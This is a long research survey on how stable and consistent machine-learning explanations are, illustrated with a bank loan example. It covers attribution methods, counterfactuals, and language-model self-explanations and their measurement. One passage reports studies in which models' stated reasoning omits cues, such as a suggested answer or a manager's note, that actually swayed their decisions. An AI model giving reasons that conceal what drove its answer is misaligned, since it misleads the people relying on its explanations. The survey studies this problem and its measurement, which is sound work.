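A gradient explanation gives the slope of the model's score. A network with ReLU units computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at edges, where the slope changes abruptly but the score does not. Suppose the bank's score falls by 0.1 for each unit of debt up to 0.50, and by 0.9 for each unit beyond that. Two applicants with debts of 0.499 and 0.501 have scores only 0.001 apart, but the gradient for debt is −0.1 for the first and −0.9 for the second.

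In an early study, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) found that minor changes to an image could greatly alter its attributions without altering the prediction (cited in Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*). Later analyses connected this problem to the smoothness of the model. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, can make a model smoother. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine data and handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, then added noise to the inputs. Shapley attributions changed less for the networks with more weight decay.

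A gradient is also more useful if the reader knows the range over which it holds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient explanation that is uninformative on its own can become informative when combined with information about local stability. In the example, the bank would have to tell the applicant with a debt of 0.499 that the reported effect of debt changes at 0.50.

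### The choice of reference input

Many attribution methods explain how an input differs from a reference, such as an applicant with zero income and zero debt, or an average applicant. For a linear score, each feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and the reference value. Suppose the score is 0.40 times income minus 0.30 times debt, and an applicant has an income of 1.00 and a debt of 0.50.

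| Reference | Attribution for income | Attribution for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income 0, debt 0 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Income 1.20, debt 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

With the zero reference, only debt counts against the applicant, but with the average reference, income counts against them more than debt does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a similar result for Integrated Gradients by Sturmfels and colleagues, who found that switching from a zero reference to an average one can change the sign of most features.

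The choice of reference image also affects how good the explanation is. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. The explanations' quality score was 0.16 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better).

If both loan applicants have the same reference, the choice of reference usually adds little to the difference between their attributions, but it can still change the wording of their letters. With a reference income of 1.01, the first applicant's income of 1.00 gets an attribution of −0.004 and the second's income of 1.02 gets 0.004. If the letters list every factor that counts against the applicant, only the first applicant's letter would mention income.

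*FRInGe* (2026) explains that Expected Gradients depends less on any single reference because it averages over many, usually drawn from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the reference is correct behaviour, because changing the reference changes the question being answered. This dependence becomes a failure only if researchers leave their reference unstated or present one answer as the only one. This is a good argument for telling applicants whom the bank compared them with.

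How the data is prepared can also change explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping numerical inputs into bands, which didn't affect the model's accuracy. The grouping changed SHAP attributions by up to 59 times as much as random sampling did, but the ranking of features hardly changed and the top three stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite: small changes in the numbers and large changes in the ranking. A bank therefore needs to check whether the numbers or the ranking are stable, depending on which its letters use.

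### Correlated features

When two features carry much of the same information, a model can rely on either one, and an explanation can divide the credit between them in many ways. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one, and sometimes spreads the importance across both. Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor reading in movement data and found that Integrated Gradients gave 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. Splitting credit this way can lower an important feature's rank.

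Some versions of SHAP replace a missing feature with values that are plausible given the known ones. If the bank's data show that people with higher incomes tend to have lower debt ratios, a change in income also changes the debt ratios the method fills in. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows how this dependence affects the SHAP values of other features. Two applicants who differ only in income can therefore get different attributions for debt ratio.

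In the largest recent measurement, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when the same kind of model was retrained with a different random seed. In the paper's example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and SHAP can rank each of them as the main factor in about half of 20 training runs.

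Caraker and colleagues also proved that, when features are correlated, no ranking based on a single model can always match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to less than 1%, but it ranks interchangeable features as tied. These results are about feature importance across a whole dataset, so they don't show how often one model gives two similar applicants different reasons. They matter for those applicants if the bank retrains its model between the two applications.

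### Several equally short counterfactuals

A refused loan applicant may be able to qualify either by paying off 3,000 of debt or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the explanation method treats these changes as equally large, a tiny difference between two applicants can determine which change it reports to each. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even a single method can return several different counterfactuals for the same model and case.

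*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) shows why a method that returns only the closest counterfactual cannot always be stable. Its example is a circular region of refusals surrounded by approvals. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre have their closest counterfactuals on opposite edges of the circle. If the radius is 1 and the applicants are 0.02 apart, their counterfactuals are 2 apart, which is 100 times as far. If the applicants are 0.002 apart, the ratio is 1,000. This happens even if the method finds the closest counterfactual exactly.

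Their solution is to return every counterfactual that is almost as close as the closest one, within some tolerance. If two refused applicants differ by less than half the tolerance, the closest counterfactual for one will appear in the other's list. The list can be infinite, so they also developed a practical version that keeps only options that differ enough from one another. In their experiments, this version was more stable than DiCE, a leading method for producing sets of counterfactuals. The applicant still has to read several suggestions, and Bove, Laugel and colleagues warn in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that such sets can contain contradictory recommendations.

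### What theory guarantees

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how much an explanation can change between two inputs. It applies to methods that remove features and record the effect on the score, including exact versions of SHAP. If the method replaces removed features with fixed reference values, or with values drawn without regard to the known features, then

$$\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d} \cdot L \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

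Here $d$ is the number of features and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the model's score can change anywhere. The main assumption is that this maximum exists, so the score may be steep but cannot jump. The theorem also assumes that the method calculates its averages exactly, although an extension covers averages estimated by sampling.

For the linear score above, $L$ is 0.5. The two applicants are 0.02 apart and there are two features, so their explanations can differ by at most 0.028. With a fixed reference, the actual difference is 0.008, because only the attribution for income changes. Method A's explanations in the earlier example differed by 0.39, about fourteen times the limit. If the bank knew that its model used this score and that method A was a version of SHAP, it could conclude that the difference came from something the theorem excludes, such as chance or a change of reference.

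If the method fills in values that fit the known features, the limit uses $L + 2BM$ instead of $L$. $B$ is the largest possible size of a prediction, which is 1 for a probability. $M$ limits how fast the plausible values of the removed features can change when the known features change, though some data have no such limit. For two normally distributed features on a standard scale, the formula from Lin and colleagues gives an $M$ of 0 if they are independent, about 1.05 if their correlation is 0.8 and about 5 if it is 0.99. Stronger correlation therefore raises the limit. For a classifier with an $L$ of 0.5, $L + 2BM$ is 0.5 if the features are independent, about 2.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 10.5 at 0.99.

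Removal-based methods compare the model's scores rather than its slopes, so the guarantee holds even where the model's function bends sharply. Gradient explanations need a stronger assumption, that the slope itself changes gradually, and ReLU networks violate it at their sharp bends.

The theorem has limited practical use for large networks because $L$ is hard to compute for them and depends on the steepest part of the whole model, which may be far from any real applicant. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often much too cautious. They also show that switching from Shapley values to leaving out one feature at a time doesn't improve the factor $2\sqrt{d}$. They conclude that for methods that give meaningful attributions, the stability of the explanation depends largely on the stability of the model.

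### When the explanation should change

Some of the differences described so far are faults of the explanation method, while others correctly reflect the model. Laugel and colleagues describe three points, a, b and c, which are close together but have very different counterfactuals. Points a and b are near different parts of the decision boundary, so the smallest change that would alter the outcome is different for each. The counterfactuals for a and c differ because the classifier itself is erratic there. The explanation method has made no mistake in either case, but both differences would lower its stability score.

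The difference between a and c may still point to a problem with the model. In a related experiment on flower data, Laugel and colleagues gave a classifier an extreme setting that created small regions with no training examples. In 17.8% of cases, the counterfactual had no continuous connection to any real example of its class. A bank with such a model might advise an applicant to aim for a combination of income and debt that the model would approve only by accident.

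Near a decision boundary, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply between similar inputs. Shapley attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Suppose two similar applicants, compared with the same reference, score 0.2 and 0.8. The sums of their attributions must then differ by 0.6, so the same explanation would be wrong for at least one of them. If the model uses two features, at least one attribution must differ by 0.3 or more.

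But an input can cross the boundary without a large change in its attributions. If the bank approves scores above 0.50, applicants with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions, while their attributions may be almost identical. Their counterfactuals must differ, since one describes how to get the loan and the other how to lose it. So whether a change in the explanation is justified depends on whether it explains the score or the decision.

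*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) examines whether counterfactuals should stay the same when the input changes slightly or vary to reflect the change. It favors stability under trivial changes, such as random noise that doesn't alter the prediction. This is sensible for measurement errors, but it would hide a real difference between a and b.

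### What the remedies cost

Averaging an explanation over neighbouring inputs makes it more stable but less specific to the applicant. Method A gave (0.40, −0.30) to applicants with incomes below 1.01 and (0.10, −0.55) to those above. The table shows the effect of averaging over all incomes within 0.02 or 0.10 of each applicant.

| Averaging range | First applicant | Second applicant | Difference between them | Change to the first applicant's explanation |
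|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.40, −0.30) | (0.10, −0.55) | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.02 either side | (0.33, −0.36) | (0.18, −0.49) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 either side | (0.27, −0.41) | (0.24, −0.44) | 0.04 | 0.18 |

With the wider range, the two explanations are nearly the same and both put debt first. This is an improvement if method A's original switch was an error. But if the model does treat incomes above 1.01 differently, both applicants receive a blended explanation that is accurate for neither. Subhash and colleagues warn that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, though smoothing slightly improved it in experiments by Yeh and colleagues.

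Bove and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and locality, meaning how closely an explanation follows the model's behaviour around one case. They argue that instability can be a failure or desirable, depending on the user's needs. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise argues that the right balance depends on the task. An applicant deciding whether to pay off debt needs local detail, while an official comparing hundreds of letters may prefer explanations that vary less.

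Drawing more samples avoids this loss of detail but takes more computation. In the data on 45,000 borrowers, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons when they used 100 background cases and in 19% when they used 1,600. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or almost 10 seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background cases, using 1,600 would take over two and a half minutes per borrower.

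An option that takes less computation is to use K-Means to replace the background data with a summary of typical cases. This greatly reduced the variation between runs but changed what SHAP was measuring. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full data 89% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

The bank could instead smooth the model by averaging its predictions over altered inputs. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that the resulting guarantees apply to the smoothed model, not the original. They also note that heavy smoothing reduces accuracy, and found that mild smoothing reduces it less. Their own guarantees rely on sampling and concern a different property, which is whether the prediction stays the same when an explanation includes a few more features.

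The statistics behind their approach would also work for similar applicants. To estimate the share who get the same main reason, within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the bank would need to draw about 185 of them at random. At 10 seconds per explanation, this would take about half an hour for each applicant.

### Who decides that two inputs are similar

Researchers usually use a distance formula to decide which inputs are similar. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that standard formulas, such as straight-line distance, typically don't measure similarity meaningfully. These formulas also don't specify how small the distance must be for two inputs to count as similar.

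People and models may compare cases by different features. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) gives the example of two red, round objects that a person may group by colour while the model has matched them by shape. Measuring distance inside a neural network doesn't necessarily remove this mismatch. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that the images a network places closest together may not be the ones people find most similar, although training can reduce the difference.

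In the loan example, two nurses who work at the same hospital and earn the same salary may consider their applications similar. The bank's formula may place them far apart because they live in different districts and have different kinds of bank account. But if the formula divides the number of missed payments by 100, an applicant with none and an applicant with one are only 0.01 apart, though a loan officer would consider the difference important.

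Bove and colleagues point out that people's expectations of stability depend on their own idea of similarity, which their knowledge and biases shape. If the nurses get different reasons, they may complain even though the bank's method has an excellent stability score, because the score was calculated without comparing their applications. A poor score may come from pairs that no customer would compare, such as a real application and a copy with random noise in every field.

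## Explanations written by language models

The stability scores described so far come from subtracting one list of numbers from another, which doesn't work for sentences. Suppose the bank now has a language model decide on loans and write the letters. "You owe too much for what you earn" and "Debts are high relative to salary" share no words but give the same reason. "Debt was a factor" and "Debt was never a factor" differ by one word but contradict each other.

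One workaround is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. But embeddings can miss small differences that matter. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) grouped explanations this way and needed a very strict similarity threshold to keep "155" apart from "156". The main alternative is to work out what an explanation implies about other cases and check whether the model behaves accordingly.

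### Testing what an explanation implies

In this test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researcher, or another language model, then writes related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. A reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to each one. The researcher then asks the model the questions and counts how many of its answers match the predictions.

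Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant and writes, "We refuse anyone with less than two years in their current job." The researcher then tests the model on five more applicants.

| New applicant | Implied answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen months in the job, double the income | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Six months in the job, no debt | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| One year in the job, large savings | Refuse | Approve | No |
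| Twenty-three months in the job | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Five years in the job, heavy debt | None | Refuse | Left out |

The explanation says nothing about people with five years in a job, so the last applicant doesn't count. Three of the other four answers match, which gives a consistency score of 0.75. As a formula,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{\lvert C^* \rvert} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[ h(x') = o(x') \right]$$

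where $C^*$ is the set of related questions that the explanation settles, $h(x')$ is the implied answer and $o(x')$ is the model's answer. The bracket counts as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

This test compares an explanation with later answers but ignores the later explanations. The model could refuse the applicant with six months in the job, as the first explanation implied, but give low income as the reason. A model can also easily score high by accident. One that refused everybody would score 1.00 with this explanation, whatever its real reasons were.

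### The first experiments

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-form written explanations. It measured counterfactual simulatability, which is whether people can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to other questions. "Counterfactual" here refers to an altered question, not to an explanation that tells an applicant what to change.

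In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would have misled anybody who used it to predict the second answer.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA) and chose the better of two replies to a post (Stanford Human Preference). They explained themselves either before answering (chain of thought) or afterwards. Language models then wrote related questions for each explanation, ten for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. People worked out the answers that the explanations implied for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 did so for the preference task. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers to the related questions that matched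 the implied answers.

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferences | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Reasoning before answering made no clear difference to the accuracy of the explanations. The test did detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, the score fell from 83.4 to 38.2.

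People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how correct and logical it seemed. Plausibility had almost no correlation with the consistency score (0.012), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little for consistency.

### Training for consistency

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to train models to give more consistent explanations. GPT-4 wrote questions whose answers should follow from an existing explanation, and Claude 2 answered them in line with that explanation. The researchers then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on these examples.

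On the four training datasets, the average consistency score rose from 66.7 to 73.3. On seven others, it rose from 76.1 to 79.4 for related questions and from 73.7 to 77.1 for rewordings of the original question. The paper reports an improvement on every dataset, but its figures show a drop from 73.9 to 72.3 for reworded questions on BoolQ.

The score can improve without a better explanation. In one example, the trained model gave nearly the same explanation as before, the release dates of two films, but its score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the related questions had changed. The training also doesn't require the explanation to be true. In the paper's illustration, the model has generated the claim that all birds can fly, so the matching training example contains the false claim that penguins can fly.

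Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 56.1 to 58.8 on the training datasets. But when LLaMA-2 generated its own training examples for StrategyQA, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers to altered questions. When the alteration was a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, a score for detecting whether the cue had swayed the model rose by 35 points. With more general related questions, prediction accuracy improved by only 2 points. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's general statements about itself, so that a model that says it refuses a kind of request refuses concrete examples of it.

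### Does the explanation add anything?

In the bank example, somebody who never saw the explanation could guess "refuse" for all four applicants and also get three right. The score of 0.75 therefore doesn't show that the explanation was informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having other language models predict the answers with and without the explanation. They report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

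$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 30%. The NSG is zero in the bank example.

Mayne and colleagues also changed the source of the related questions, taking similar pairs from real data, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two recorded features. In the 2023 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and a related question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

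The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 such pairs. For every model, explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

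Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the shortfall. The researchers calculated the highest NSG that someone could reach by knowing each model's most likely answer to every question. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured 36%, and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with a measured 35%. So chance explains about a third of the gap between the measured NSG and 100% for Qwen3-32B, and about a seventh for Gemma-3-27B.

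Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with those of a model from a different family that had given the same answer, for example using GPT-5's explanations in place of Claude 4.5's. The NSG dropped by 2 to 4 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the small size of the drop also means that about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

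Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with 28 people and found a smaller benefit. Explanations raised the accuracy of participants' predictions about GPT-4 from 61.4% to 63.4%. The effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had made the related questions.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) moved the test from prepared questions to real conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour, proposed an explanation and tested it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Repeating each prompt 30 times makes it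 much less likely that chance variation will be mistaken for the effect of an edit. Training models to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour worked in new settings, but training them to write explanations gave mixed results.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question is the closest equivalent to adding slight noise to an image, since the meaning stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and human reviewers of a sample agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. They also turned off random sampling, so any change in a model's output had to come from the wording.

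Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but many individual results changed, some for the better and some for the worse. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 2 points, while results differed in this way for 22% of questions. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so later models may be more consistent.

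These figures cover only answers. If the bank's model approves an application and then refuses a reworded version of it, the two letters have to differ, and the problem is in the decision. Unreliable explanations are easier to identify when the answer stays the same.

A test also has to distinguish alterations that should change the answer from those that shouldn't. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that more than half of the alterations in existing datasets were weak. It separately scores whether a model changes its answer after a strong alteration and whether it keeps its answer after a weak one. When the question was altered, models often did well at changing their answers after strong alterations but poorly at keeping them after weak ones.

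### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their explanations, like LIME's, can change when the same input is run again. Small models often fail to repeat even the answer. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models with 2 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions ten times and found that they typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Medium-sized models appeared to be much more consistent.

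A language model can give different reasons for the same answer. Shergadwala had language models judge whether texts from two human-resources applications followed their instructions, such as staying under a word limit. Each model repeated the task many times, giving a yes or no and a justification each time. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala extracted the key evidence from each justification, such as the word count, and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common version.

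This share was as low as 19% for counting tasks, between 35% and 83% for matters of tone and style, and above 90% when the judge only had to find particular items in the text. In a counting task, a judge might report 155 words in one run and 162 in the next. At most one count can be right, but both are under a limit of 200, so the verdict stays the same.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports a similar pattern from running each case three times. In 38 of 100 combinations of a Llama model and a case, all three decisions matched but the text of the reason changed. The same happened in 22 of 100 combinations for GPT-OSS models. The paper compared exact wording, so some of these texts may give the same reason in different words.

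### Changing an irrelevant detail

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in medical cases and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across the versions, with about 23,000 cases for each set of pronouns. The similarity between embeddings of the reasoning averaged about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning, and was below roughly 0.73 for the least similar 5% of pairs.

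The researchers read a sample of low-scoring pairs and found four kinds of difference. GPT-4.1 sometimes attributed the diagnosis to a different symptom, ordered its steps differently, added or dropped a step in diagnosis or treatment, or changed only its tone. These differences could appear even when the diagnosis was the same.

It is hard to tell how much the pronouns mattered, because two runs with the same pronoun would also differ somewhat, and that comparison is needed as a baseline for interpreting the scores. Pronouns can also be medically relevant. One of the findings linked to a change of symptom was hirsutism, male-pattern hair growth in women, so changing "she" to "he" changes the medical facts of the case.

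### Consistent but unfaithful

Suppose the bank's form includes a note from the branch manager saying whether to approve the loan, and the model usually follows it. If every refusal letter gives debt as the reason, and the manager mostly rejects people with high debt, the letters will be consistent and predict most decisions correctly, but they will omit the note the model relied on. A consistency test can reveal this only if one of its questions changes the note and keeps the debt the same.

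*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options. These changes could alter the model's answer without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

Attempts to improve explanations can make them more convincing but less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which small edits to a text would change their own decisions. One prompting method produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasoning, but fewer of those edits changed the decision. Larger models' explanations were more faithful overall.

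### What automatic judges get wrong

Comparing thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often automate it. Embedding similarity scores can be too low or too high. Ghosh and colleagues found low scores for pairs that differed only in tone, while two justifications that cite different word counts can score high. Shergadwala's strict threshold distinguishes justifications that cite different numbers, but it also applied to judgements of tone. There it may have counted rewordings of one reason as different reasons, so the figures of 35% to 83% could be too low.

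A language model can act as the judge instead, though how well this works depends on the question. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged whether an explanation fitted its label, and agreed with a human almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Working out what an explanation implies is harder. In the 2023 experiments on StrategyQA, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, about the same as people's agreement with one another. Hong and Roth found that their judge made the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Their participants had to guess every answer, whereas readers in the 2023 experiments could set aside questions that the explanation didn't settle.

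Language models used as judges may also be unreliable. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 court documents. Agreement was fair at best, and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

Incomplete explanations pose a different problem, because two of them can give different reasons and both be true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model mentions only the assets. If it mentioned only the home to a second family in the same position, a judge asked whether the reasons match would report a failure, but one asked whether each reason is correct would not.

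Arunkumar V tested three language models as judges on 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several possible reasons. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that covered enough reasons to reverse the refusal from those that didn't. When asked instead whether changing the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated a sufficient explanation above an insufficient one 97% of the time. Gemma-4-31B did so 92% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

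These results suggest asking a judge what each letter implies for a particular new applicant, then checking whether the implications conflict. A researcher would first need to test the judge on cases with known answers, since a weak judge can fail even on a well-chosen question.

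## What participants have been asked

Researchers can also ask people how consistent or predictable they found the explanations, which measures perceived reliability. Few studies have done this, and most of their questions do not make clear what participants should compare.

Suppose the bank shows its letters to loan officers and asks them to rate the statement "The letters were consistent" from 1 to 5. The value of their ratings depends on four things:

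- **Explanation or system.** An officer may find the bank's decisions predictable but its letters erratic, so the question has to make clear which it is about.
- **Several cases or one.** An officer who has read only one letter has nothing to compare it with.
- **Similar pairs.** Suppose applications fall into 100 equally common kinds, and only two of the same kind count as similar. An officer who reads ten letters at random has a 37% chance of seeing even one similar pair. The other officers cannot notice that similar applicants get different reasons.
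- **Justified change or fault.** If the model itself switches from debt to job history at a certain income, letters that change there are accurate. Officers who see only the letters cannot tell this bank from one whose model relies on debt throughout and whose explanation method is wrong.

### Searching for fiction

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 articles and found one that measured reliability. In *Evaluating Reliability in Explainable Search*, Dey and colleagues (2021) studied people searching for fiction books and asked them, "Did you find the explanations to be unpredictable across different queries?" They also asked whether the explanations were trustworthy and used an eye tracker to record how long participants looked at them. Zhang and colleagues list the question about unpredictability but not its scores.

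The question is clearly about explanations and covers more than one case, but different queries are not necessarily similar. Somebody who searches for books like a detective novel and then for books like a romance should get different reasons, and could answer "yes, unpredictable" even if the explanations were working properly. A constant explanation would get the best result on this question, as it would with stability scores.

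The question measures only participants' impressions, so it cannot replace a stability score. But it could reveal a problem that the score misses, such as reasons that vary in ways readers find confusing.

The same research group described a fiction search engine in Polley, Koparde and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Trustworthiness in the context of Explainable Search*. The user picks a book, and the engine, SIMFIC 2.0, looks for similar ones in a collection of 1,200 English and 470 German books. It compares features such as sentence length, sentiment and number of characters. For the results as a whole, it shows the features with the largest weights in a linear model fitted to those results. For each individual book, it shows the three features on which that book is closest to the chosen one, using the distance

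$$d = \frac{\lvert r - q \rvert}{\lvert r \rvert + \lvert q \rvert}$$

where $q$ is the feature's value for the chosen book and $r$ is its value for the result. If the typical sentence has 20 words in one book and 22 in the other, the distance is 2/42, or about 0.048.

Showing only three features can make similar books look less alike than they are. Suppose reading ease ranks third for one novel, with a distance of 0.060, and sentiment ranks fourth, with 0.061. If the two distances are swapped for an almost identical novel, the screen shows sentiment instead of reading ease. Both explanations are accurate, and the formula involves no randomness, but a reader could reasonably call the change unpredictable. The features shown for the results as a whole can also change between similar searches, because the engine fits a new linear model for each search.

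Polley and colleagues tested the engine in a laboratory with 24 people. Each participant also used two search engines without explanations, one that compared the books' words and one that returned more or less random books. The researchers discarded eight responses that had too few clicks or very short recordings. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | SIMFIC 2.0 | Word comparison | Random |
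|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the reasons for the results as a whole | 3.92 | No explanations | No explanations |
| Trust in the reasons for individual books | 3.71 | No explanations | No explanations |
| Trust in the engine for future searches | 3.92 | 3.28 | 3.21 |

The differences in the last row between SIMFIC 2.0 and the other two engines were statistically significant, but the ratings are weak evidence about reliability. Polley and colleagues defined a trustworthy system as one that gives fair and reliable results along with its explanations. They told participants that a search for films like *Titanic*, for instance, should return other romantic films or films with the same director or actors, which is an example of good results rather than consistent reasons.

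The random engine scored 3.21, almost as high as the one that compared words. Participants may have found it hard to judge whether two long novels were similar, or they may have avoided low ratings. Either would make the 3.92 for the reasons less impressive, and the study had no second set of explanations to compare it with.

### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. Participants rate ten statements about how well explanations help them understand causes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The seventh statement is "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations."

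As Zhang and colleagues note, the scale was developed from the earlier System Usability Scale. The seventh item is probably based on that scale's statement "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system". The new item is about explanations instead of the system, which makes it much more relevant to reliability, and the plural "explanations" implies a comparison.

But the new version is worded negatively, so people can agree with it for different reasons. A loan officer who carefully compared twenty letters and found no contradictions can truthfully choose "strongly agree", but so can one who never thought to compare them or who read only one letter.

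Combining the ratings into a total score hides the answer further. The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50, the highest possible sum. Suppose one officer finds serious inconsistencies and gives the seventh statement a 1, but gives the other nine a 5. That officer's score is 46/50, or 0.92. An officer who gives every statement a 4 scores 0.80, so the officer who found serious inconsistencies appears more satisfied with the explanations.

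In the original demonstration, a doctor used the scale to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, and the total was 0.86. That total is possible with any rating of the seventh statement, from 1 to 5. Studies that use the scale therefore provide evidence about inconsistency only if they report the rating of that statement separately.

Zhang and colleagues list the scale as a measure of explanation quality, which they treat separately from reliability. Their examples include a study of visualisations for non-experts and one of an interface for specialists in brain-computer communication. Researchers can therefore ask participants about inconsistencies without the survey counting their study under reliability.

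Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues (2022) used the item to evaluate linguistic summaries, sentences that describe patterns across many cases. They generated these summaries from SHAP attributions for a model that classified people's mental state. For the bank, such a summary might be "In most refusals, debt counted strongly against the applicant."

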